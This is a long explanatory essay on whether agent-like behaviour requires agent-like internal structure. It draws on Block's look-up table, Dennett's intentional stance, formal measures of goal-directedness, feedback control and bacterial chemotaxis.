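# What causal structure a system needs to count as an agent

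## What does it mean to ask for the causes behind agent-like behaviour?

Broadly, an agent is something with the capacity to act, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists apply the word to different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a sense so broad that anything that enters into causal relations is an agent, which makes agents virtually everywhere. Philosophers more often reserve the word for beings that perform intentional actions. People who study AI systems tend to use a definition somewhere in between. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define agency as goal-directedness, or "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". By this definition, bacteria, football teams and governments are all agents.

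Agent-like behaviour reliably steers a system's surroundings towards some outcome across varied circumstances. Two systems can behave this way for very different reasons. One might contain a model of the world and use it to work out what to do. Another might follow a routine that natural selection favoured, or look up its moves in a list that somebody else wrote. Asking for the causes behind agent-like behaviour means asking which explanation holds for a given system, and whether its being an agent depends on the answer.

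Computer science has a simple version of the problem. *Behavior versus structure*, a short explainer from research on the theory of agents, compares two ways of sorting a list. Bubblesort passes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Quicksort picks one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and does the same to each part. Both turn any list into the same sorted list, so someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which program had run. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it.

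In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a more extreme version, a machine that converses by teletype for an hour. Its programmers have listed every string of sentences that two parties could type in that time, keeping only those in which the machine's side makes sense. The list is extremely long but finite. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a string that begins with ABC and types its fourth sentence, and so on. The replies are sensible whatever the interrogator types, yet Block held that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because anything clever it types, such as a pun, was thought of by its programmers.

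Block was writing about intelligence, and not everyone accepts his conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, attributes the machine's shortcoming to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. The case is useful whichever view is right, because it shows how far removed a performance can be from the thinking behind it. Block compared his machine with a two-way radio. A radio also emits sensible replies, but the person at the other end has to hear the questions. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so no signal from the interrogator ever reaches them.

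### Behaviour, structure and what lies upstream

People tend to merge three questions when they use the word "agent". The behavioural question is whether a system steers its surroundings in the way just described, which an observer can settle by varying the circumstances and watching what the system does. The structural question is whether the system has the internal organisation that people expect of an agent. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) gives a working description of that organisation in three parts: a world model that updates with observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of values that selects among those outcomes. The upstream question is whether such structure is anywhere among the causes of the behaviour, either inside the system now or in the evolution, learning,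 training or design that produced the system.

Block's machine, as he describes it, separates behaviour, internal mechanism and history. Its conversation is sensible, but nothing inside the machine plans it, and the people who did the planning did so earlier.

Definitions of agency often mix questions about a system's behaviour with questions about what causes it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes three minimum requirements for an AI agent: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour that involves multi-step planning, and a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. An outsider can check the effect, but checking the representation requires looking inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects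 to definitions that rely only on observed behaviour. If agency is a capacity for certain behaviour, and the only evidence for that capacity is the behaviour itself, then the definition is circular and gives no way to tell when appearances mislead.

A "no" to the structural question may sometimes mean only that a system's modelling and planning can't be separated. John Wentworth, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), tries to make the question more precise by asking for separable parts. He describes a search process as a subsystem that takes in a goal, gives out a plan, and otherwise barely interacts with the rest of the system. A proof that something merely behaves as if it contained a model and a search process would not satisfy him. Alex Flint, commenting on the post, described a program that would be hard to test this way. It starts with some plan, samples many possible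 world models, scores each model against the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly for each one in proportion to its score. Given enough time, it should arrive at the same plan as a program that models first and plans afterwards, but its overall picture of the world would not be stored anywhere in its memory.

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In 2024, Altair wrote that researchers still lacked a conjecture precise enough to prove or refute. Some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett, do not think this question must be settled before we ascribe beliefs and goals to a system. On Dennett's intentional stance, it is right to ascribe them whenever doing so predicts the system's behaviour well.

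### Why the answer matters

Another of Flint's examples shows why causes matter for predicting what a system will do. Suppose a programmer discovers an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, automates an attack that exploits it, and sets a computer to launch the attack in 24 hours. From outside, the computer appears to be taking over machines across the internet, though it has no world model and plans nothing. Adam Jermyn replied that the takeover would last only until someone patched the flaw, whereas a system with a model and a planner could look for another flaw. Until the patch, the two systems might behave identically.

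*Behavior versus structure* concludes that a system's structure determines everything it could do, including on inputs nobody has tried. It also claims that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general. That seems too strong, because a planner with a poor model of new conditions will plan badly in them. Flint pointed out that a very general modelling and planning algorithm connected to real sensors and motors would do nothing interesting, because it would be too slow.

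The causes behind a system's behaviour also affect who is responsible for it. Most people would blame the programmer for the attack, not the computer, much as Block credits a programmer with the pun. But he argued that if engineers gave a machine general means of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own even though people designed it, just as a person's intelligence is their own even though it is largely their parents' work.

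The answer also affects where researchers should look for a machine's goals. If a trained network represents a goal, they may be able to find it in the network's internal activity. If the network has only habits that training rewarded, the training process is a better place to look, and the habits may not serve any goal in unfamiliar conditions.

This thin notion of agency does not include moral agency, free will or consciousness. Finding out where the planning happened may help to decide which person to blame, but it does not show that a machine can bear blame. MacDermott and colleagues require an agent to have more than one option, but explicitly do not require its choice to be free from causal influence. One can also study what causes a system's behaviour without deciding whether it feels anything, though public debate tends to turn quickly to consciousness. Noema's *Why AI Doesn't Need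 A 'Mind' To Matter* recounts how a Wired journalist posed as an AI agent on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and had most success with a post about an agent's anxiety over mortality.

### Policy and environment

Altair uses the word "policy" for anything that may or may not be an agent, to avoid prejudging the issue. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Everything the policy acts on is its environment. The two form a loop. The policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action. The environment then changes state in response and produces the next observation.

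In symbols, let *s* be the state of the environment and *m* the policy's memory. The policy sees only obs(*s*), which usually reveals part of *s* and not the whole. One turn of the loop is then

*m*′ = Φ<sub>policy</sub>(*m*, obs(*s*))

*s*′ = Φ<sub>env</sub>(*s*, act(*m*′))

where each Φ is a rule for updating a state and act(*m*′) is the action that follows from the new memory. Altair remarks that the set-up is symmetrical. Swap the labels and the environment becomes a policy acting on the system, so taking part in such a loop cannot by itself single out the agent.

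A frozen policy follows a rule that no longer changes. Its memory may still change, so a network with fixed weights can respond to what happened earlier in a game or a conversation.

How much a policy's success tells us about how it works depends on the range of environments it succeeds in. In a maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the end, so solving such a maze doesn't show that a system plans. Even a policy that succeeds in many environments could be a giant look-up table that pairs every possible sequence of observations with an action. If each observation is a single bit, there are 2<sup>*t*</sup> sequences of length *t*, which is about a million for 20 steps and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100. No one could build such a table for a long task in a rich environment, but in principle one exists for any policy that performs well over a finite time.

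### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second with every other variable held fixed. *Causality: A brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a sprinkler on a lawn. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green when the sprinkler is on, and turns green 30% of the time when the sprinkler is off. The graph has one arrow, from sprinkler to grass.

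With these numbers the grass is green 51% of the time, and someone who notices green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green should leave it at 30%. Painting is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes, without changing how the other variables work. Turning the sprinkler on by hand is also an intervention, but it does change the probability that the grass is green. The arrow from sprinkler to grass represents this difference between the two interventions, which can't be inferred from the correlation between sprinkler and grass.

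Interventions do not need anyone to carry them out. If they did, an account of agents in terms of interventions would presuppose agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention in this sense "has no essential connection with human action", and a falling branch that knocked the sprinkler on would count as one.

Standard causal graphs contain no cycles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018), so the loop of observation and action has to be unrolled in time, with each action pointing to the next observation. Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which variables the graph includes. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the lawn's owner, Mr Jones, had a broken sprinkler, he would have no agency in a graph of the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden.

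### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A proposed requirement for agency is not necessary if some clear case of an agent lacks it, and not sufficient if something that is clearly not an agent has it. For example, using the key is necessary for opening a locked door without force if the door never opens that way without it, but it is not sufficient if the door may also be bolted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) distinguishes a reason for thinking that something is true from the reason why it is true. The door's opening is a reason for thinking that someone used the key, but it is not the reason why they used it. Likewise, agent-like behaviour might be good evidence that a system is a planner without being what makes it one. The evidence may also fall short of certainty. Wentworth wants a proof only that a system which robustly steers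 distant parts of the world very probably contains a world model and a search process, so a look-up table that arose by an unlikely accident would not refute the claim.

### Test cases

Eight cases are useful for trying out any proposed requirement, partly because people disagree about several of them.

- A rock rolls downhill, lodges in a pipe and blocks it. The water stays back for as long as the rock stays put.
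- A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below a set temperature, and off again when the room is warm enough.
- A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* moves in straight runs broken by random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, and so drifts towards the food.
- A digger wasp drags its paralysed prey to the burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. In the classic account, if an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects again, time after time.
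- An ant colony finds food and shifts workers to where there is work. Each ant responds to local cues such as scent, and none has a plan for the colony.
- A giant look-up table finds the row for what it has observed so far and gives out the action listed there. Block's conversation machine is close to one.
- A game-playing network with fixed weights learned chess or Go over a great many games. Its training has ended, and it now turns positions into moves by a rule that stays the same.
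- A language model that uses tools writes text that a surrounding program treats as commands, for instance to search the web or run code. The program feeds the results back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes present-day agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and able to work in open environments, for which they have no complete task-specific model. Earlier systems had each of these properties; the novelty is that one general-purpose system now has them all.

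## Can behaviour alone make something an agent?

Daniel Dennett holds that behaviour alone can make something an agent, if it has the right kind of pattern. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out the outcome from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the system will do what it is designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose, and then expect it to pursue those desires in the light of those beliefs.

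For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just being an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He was writing about belief, but researchers who measure agency have adopted his criterion and count a system as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well.

Dennett excludes some things that behave as if they had beliefs. A lectern behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but he excludes it because attributing that belief and desire to it predicts nothing his audience didn't already know. A thermostat only just qualifies as a believer. We could attribute half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler to it, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little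 ties those beliefs to heat. As engineers gave it eyes, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would fit fewer and fewer other jobs, and its insides would have to become far more complicated. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real beliefs begin.

### The stance is a choice, but the pattern is not

Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would have no use for the intentional stance, so humans would be believers only to less clever observers. Dennett replied that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. A Martian might calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares. But it would miss something real if it did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

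Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots mostly alternate in blocks of ten black and ten white, one can send that rule and a list of exceptions instead, which is much shorter.

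His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule about their neighbours. Some configuration of roughly 10<sup>13</sup> cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess. An observer could predict its behaviour by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move for White. The second method will sometimes fail, but it takes far less calculation.

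Dennett accepts that, on his view, two people might interpret the same woman, Ella, differently and both predict her well for years, though one expects her to kill herself and the other does not. Each treats the occasional failure as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is really hers. The philosopher James McAllister raises the related difficulty that empirical data contain many patterns, and it is hard to tell which are evidence of something in the world. A short description of behaviour shows that it is regular, but not what makes it regular. Dennett regards the pattern in human behaviour as beyond doubt, but treats a matching pattern in the brain as a hypothesis, which he expects to prove correct in some form.

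### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. Their method takes in a trajectory, which is the sequence of everything a system observed and did, and gives out the probability that the system is an agent and not a device. A device is a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it. The observer starts by giving each kind of explanation a probability of one half. Let *M*<sub>agent</sub> be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and *M*<sub>device</sub> the same average over all the rules. Bayes' rule then gives

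P(agent | trajectory) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

The averaging prevents devices from always being the better explanation. For any trajectory, a big enough set of rules contains one that fits it, but each rule gets only a tiny share of the initial probability.

Orseau and colleagues tried to tell agents from devices by behaviour alone, using a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared treating the triangle as an agent, whose goal was one of the balloons, with treating it as a device, which responded only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. The device could follow any of about 10<sup>14</sup> rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were more than 900 to one that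 it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it turned at every wall, a simple reactive rule explained its movement better than a goal did, although a human observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

In another trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. The device explanation was far more probable if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation was far more probable once the researchers allowed occasional changes of goal. The triangle's behaviour was the same in both calculations, so the result depended on which hypotheses the observer allowed. This is why Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective.

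They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. Their approach therefore strongly favours describing the network as an agent, even though it only reacts.

Vojtěch Kovařík, who works on game theory and AI safety, has proposed a looser test. An observer starts with a system, a list of events to predict, and a family of models that the observer already regards as agent-like, such as planners with adjustable goals. The observer picks a model from the family, uses it to assign probabilities to the events, and calculates the expected squared error of those predictions. If the error is low, the system behaves like an agent as far as that observer is concerned.

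Kovařík thinks a person can still be agent-like even if we have a good physical model of them, whereas Orseau and colleagues make the two kinds of explanation compete. He thinks much of the confusion about agency comes from supposing that a good physical model rules agency out. He leaves open how low the prediction error must be, since some environments are harder to predict than others. He also thinks a model can be accurate without resembling what it predicts. For example, a giant look-up table might predict everything you do, even though you are not a look-up table.

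### How goal-directed is a mouse?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards a particular goal. Their method requires the decisions to examine, a candidate goal, and either a causal model of the situation or an environment in which one can run different policies. The goal may be a utility function, which scores each outcome, or just a set of variables that such a function might depend on. The result is zero or higher, and measures how much better one can predict the decisions by assuming the goal than by guessing at random.

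In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The calculation has three steps.

1. For every level of success that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Randomness here means entropy, and choosing the most random policy avoids building in other assumptions. Including every level means that a clumsy mouse can still count as goal-directed. In this example, each policy chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility), where *β* stands for how rational the mouse is.
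2. Find the *β* that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of approaching the cheese.
3. Compare the accuracy of that prediction with the accuracy of a coin toss:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as always reaching it.

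Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. A mouse searching for cheese looks no different from one wandering about if the maze contains no cheese, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. The measure gives every policy a score of zero in both cases. That seems reasonable if the score is read as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it should be. When nothing the mouse does makes a difference, its movements give no evidence about what it wants, so a score of zero doesn't show that it has no goal.

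Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that different goals can produce the same behaviour. In one small maze, a mouse would behave the same way whether it wanted a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

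An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues themselves illustrates the problem. They widened the target area in a grid and calculated the best policy for reaching any part of it. The policy went to the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares alone, a narrower goal than the one it was calculated for. They also point out that a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" is its own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

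### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every part of the concept of agency depends on choices like these. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Whether a system qualifies has a yes-or-no answer only relative to a reference frame, which specifies how to judge each of the four conditions.

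Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on choices made by whoever describes it. One can draw its boundary in several places, and whether it is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have that as its goal, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Whether a working thermostat adapts depends on what counts as adapting, since its output changes with the temperature but it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

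*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. Dependence on a frame doesn't by itself imply this. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet a train's speed relative to the track is a fact about the train. The analogy is imperfect, though, because physicists have rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically and describe the choice between them as arbitrary. They suggest that predictive power might guide the choice, which would bring their account back to Dennett's.

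### What would the system do elsewhere?

Systems that behave alike in the situations an observer has seen may behave very differently in others. Block gives the example of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that looked for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It was very good at fooling people in short conversations, but it rarely fooled them for long if they set out to test its limits.

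Behaviour can also make a system look less capable than it is. For example, the best poker player at the table can lose because of bad cards. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if different first moves lead them to different parts of the environment.

A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that potential behaviour counts too, such as what the poker player would do with other cards or what the mouse would do if there were cheese. Block worked out a careful version of this reply for intelligence, defining it as the capacity to respond sensibly to verbal stimuli "whatever they may be". He chose "capacity" because an intelligent system might be paralysed or have reasons to hide its intelligence.

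To learn about potential behaviour, an observer usually has to intervene, for example by changing what the system's actions lead to. Watching is not enough to identify a goal because, as Abel and colleagues note, any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that gives every outcome zero. If two interpretations still did equally well after every possible test, Dennett would say there was nothing further to find out.

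### The look-up table

Block devised his conversation machine as a counterexample to this stronger kind of behaviourism. In a conversation of up to an hour, the machine would respond sensibly to anything the interrogator might type, so its potential behaviour is as sensible as its actual behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' method would use only its trajectory, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure only its probabilities of acting one way or another, so neither could distinguish it from a person who behaved the same way. The machine also meets Dennett's criterion, because one can predict a great deal about its replies by treating it as a sensible speaker.

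If the machine is unintelligent despite how it behaves, behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence. Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. The processing need not resemble ours. Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved as we do but had very different psychological mechanisms.

The same argument applies to agency, with a table of actions in place of a table of replies. Such tables grow even faster when each observation carries more than one bit. With ten possible observations at each step, a table needs 10<sup>20</sup> rows for the twentieth step alone. A machine that wrote a billion rows a second would need more than 3,000 years to write them. Conversation requires far larger tables. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist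 Drew McDermott (2013) lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10<sup>715</sup> possible opening messages, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. A definition of agency has to hold in every possible case, so a table that no one could build is still a counterexample. Anyone who defines agency by behaviour alone must accept that the table is an agent. Some people do accept this, and their view is coherent if their notion of agency is thin enough.

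The size of the table matters much more if behaviour is only supposed to be evidence of agency. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing this way, arguing that he needed his test to work only in the actual world. Dennett's remarks about complexity help explain why it might. Designers find that adding a few more inputs to a system can multiply its internal complexity many times over. The brain is compact and fast yet copes with a vast range of situations, so it must rely on economical principles. Likewise, if a real system does well in a great many situations, something more compact than a table must be producing its behaviour. But that need not be a planner with a model of the world. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, is far smaller than a table of Go positions and plays well without searching ahead.

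Drew McDermott questions whether the table is unintelligent. He imagines that cognitive scientists have a program that models a human mind. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, the program could receive only a finite number of inputs, and an automatic procedure could replace more and more of its computation with stored results until only a table was left. He argues that we should grant this optimised version whatever mental states we would grant the original program. In his view, people dismiss the table because they think about the simple lookup routine and forget about the table as a whole.

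This shows that using a simple look-up routine does not prove that a system lacks intelligence, but it is less convincing for agency if being an agent means weighing up options. All the weighing happened while the procedure was filling in the rows, and none happens when the finished table is used. An identical table could also arise by chance, with no earlier program whose mental states it could share.

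## Is a feedback loop enough?

A look-up table and a planner can behave alike, so anyone who wants to count only the planner as an agent has to appeal to how the behavior is caused. One of the simplest causal requirements is a feedback loop, in which the effects of a system's actions return to it as input and alter what it does next. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used such loops to explain purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

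Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed towards a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, even though people design it for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and feedback gave them a more precise criterion. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does, in a way that tends to close the gap. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

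The torpedo turns because of the sound reaching it now, so its behaviour involves no backward causation. Teleology had a bad reputation because people took it to mean that a future goal causes present behaviour.

Feedback can also make a system miss its goal. If a light-seeking machine overshoots every time it turns towards a moving lamp, each correction may be bigger than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water towards their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely, and the water spills.

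### Heating a room

Suppose that on a cold day a room would be 10 degrees below its set temperature with the heater off. A controller with gain *K* supplies *K* degrees of warming for every degree by which the room still falls short. Once the temperature settles, the remaining shortfall *e* is the original 10 degrees minus the warming:

*e* = 10 − *Ke*, so *e* = 10 / (1 + *K*)

The room stays 2 degrees too cold with *K* = 4 and 1 degree too cold with *K* = 9. No gain brings the shortfall to zero, because the heater would be off if there were no shortfall. If the room is slow to respond, a very high gain also makes the temperature overshoot again.

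A controller that sums past errors does better. Its output keeps rising while the room is too cold and falling while it is too warm, so it can settle only when the error is zero. Suppose the output rises by half a degree per hour for each degree of shortfall, and the room responds at once. The shortfall drops from 10 degrees to about 3.7 after two hours, and to less than 0.1 after ten. Industrial controllers often combine both methods with a response to how fast the error is changing, but only the summing removes the error completely (Quanta Magazine, 2019).

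This works for a constant disturbance. If the weather made the room lose another degree every hour, the same controller would leave it 2 degrees too cold. Control theorists generalise this limitation in the internal model principle.

### How bacteria find food

Swimming bacteria also sum past errors. *E. coli* changes direction by tumbling, and it finds food by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. To do this it has to detect a gradient, which is difficult for something 2 micrometres long. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in one gradient to which bacteria respond strongly, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell differ by one part in 10,000. At low concentrations there might be about 60 molecules near each end, and that number would vary by about eight through chance alone.

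They suspected that the cell compares concentrations over time instead. To test this, they moved *Salmonella*, which swims in a similar way, from one uniform concentration of the amino acid serine to another within a fifth of a second. A cell that compared its two ends would have found no difference. After a sudden rise in serine, the bacteria swam unusually smoothly and took up to five minutes to return to normal. After a sudden fall, they tumbled frequently and took about 12 seconds to recover. Since the serine was evenly spread and its concentration was no longer changing, the cells must have retained some trace of the earlier concentration. A cell that swims at 30 micrometres per second and remembers the past minute is in effect comparing places about 1,000 body lengths apart.

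*E. coli* stores this memory on its receptors. As the textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains, active receptors send a signal that makes the cell tumble. When an attractant such as serine binds to them, they become less active, so the cell tumbles less. An enzyme called CheR slowly adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active again, and another called CheB removes them. Binding therefore reflects the present concentration, while the methyl groups reflect the recent past. In a simple model, CheR works at a constant rate and CheB acts only on active receptors:

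rate of change of methylation = constant − removal rate(receptor activity)

Methylation settles only when methyl groups are added and removed at the same rate, which happens at one level of activity whatever the concentration of attractant. Methylation therefore does the same job as the output of the heater that sums past errors. Yi, Huang and colleagues analysed chemotaxis in these terms in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. The same mechanism explains how the cell compares concentrations over time, because once methylation has cancelled out the effect of the background concentration, only changes affect tumbling. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that mutants without working versions of the two enzymes made no short-term comparisons and did not adapt to small changes within 12 seconds.

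Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) varied the amounts of the proteins involved. As they raised the amount of CheR, the cells' adaptation time fell from about 22 minutes to one, and their normal tumbling rate more than tripled. But at every CheR level tested except zero, the cells returned to within about 20% of their earlier tumbling rate. The precision seems to come from how the circuit is arranged, and does not depend on exact amounts of each protein.

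Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that adaptation becomes less precise at high concentrations, probably because the receptors run out of places for methyl groups. In their simulations, moderate imprecision hardly slowed the cells' climb up a gradient, but it left them more spread out around the peak.

Bacterial chemotaxis involves two feedback loops. One is inside the cell and keeps receptor activity near a set point, which has nothing to do with where the food is. The other runs through the water, since each turn changes what the cell will sense next. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) calls this second loop behavioural feedback. It takes the cell to food but has no set point, because the cell compares the present with the past, not with a target. So even a standard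 example of biological feedback fits the 1943 definition awkwardly.

### Persistence and plasticity

Other philosophers described goal-directed behaviour by two properties, persistence and plasticity. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo is persistent because it returns to its course after the noise of passing whales draws it away, and plastic because it can find its target ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

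They measure persistence as

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *G*/*N* is the fraction of moves that go towards the goal and *R* is the fraction expected by chance. For *E. coli* in a channel with a steady gradient, *P* was only about 0.04 along most of the channel. Since *R* was one half, about 52% of the moves went the right way. Plasticity is 1 divided by the extra distance travelled for each extra unit of starting distance, so a system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another, counting only those that reached the line. A person who had to find a hidden heat source by touch scored 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against ranking the two, because the tasks were so different, and they set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

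A ball in a bowl would do well on both measures. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and rolls back if someone nudges it. The force pulling it back grows with its distance from the bottom, much as the heater's output grows with the shortfall. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball as passive, because it supplies none of the energy for its movement. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded it because it has no internal parts that respond to one another the way the torpedo's rudder responds to its sound detectors.

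A thermostat makes Nagel's point easier to see. If someone holds an ice cube against its sensor, the heater will come on even in a room that is already too warm. The heater responds to a signal about the temperature, which can be wrong, whereas the ball has no such signal.

But if we required a separate signal, a thermostat would still count as an agent, and so would the governor of a steam engine. In a governor, two weights spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, moving a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the weights drop and the valve opens. A simple governor also leaves an error like the heater's, since the engine runs slightly slower under a heavier load.

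Some people count simple feedback devices as agents. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from a research group in Brussels, lists thermostats among systems with "goal-directed or agentic, self-correcting behaviour". This view is consistent, but it implies that feedback can't be what separates agents from look-up tables, because a thermostat is practically a look-up table with two rows, one for "too cold" and one for "warm enough". Any larger table would also be part of a feedback loop if someone connected it to sensors and motors.

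If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, a thermostat would still keep switching it on when the room was cold. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require more than correction. A system must also start an action in relation to a goal and end it sensibly, by recognising when it has succeeded and otherwise persisting or giving up. They connect these goals to the system maintaining itself, which a thermostat does not have to do.

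### Optimisation without an agent

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both what is being changed and what is changing it, so Flint doesn't have to decide which part does the steering. For example, builders, bricks and a blueprint together form an optimising system. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back.

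The ball in the bowl counts too. A satellite does not, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return. A cap on a bottle of water keeps the water in, but it doesn't count either, because a molecule that was already outside would not go back. The rock that blocks a pipe also doesn't count, because nothing would return it if someone knocked it loose.

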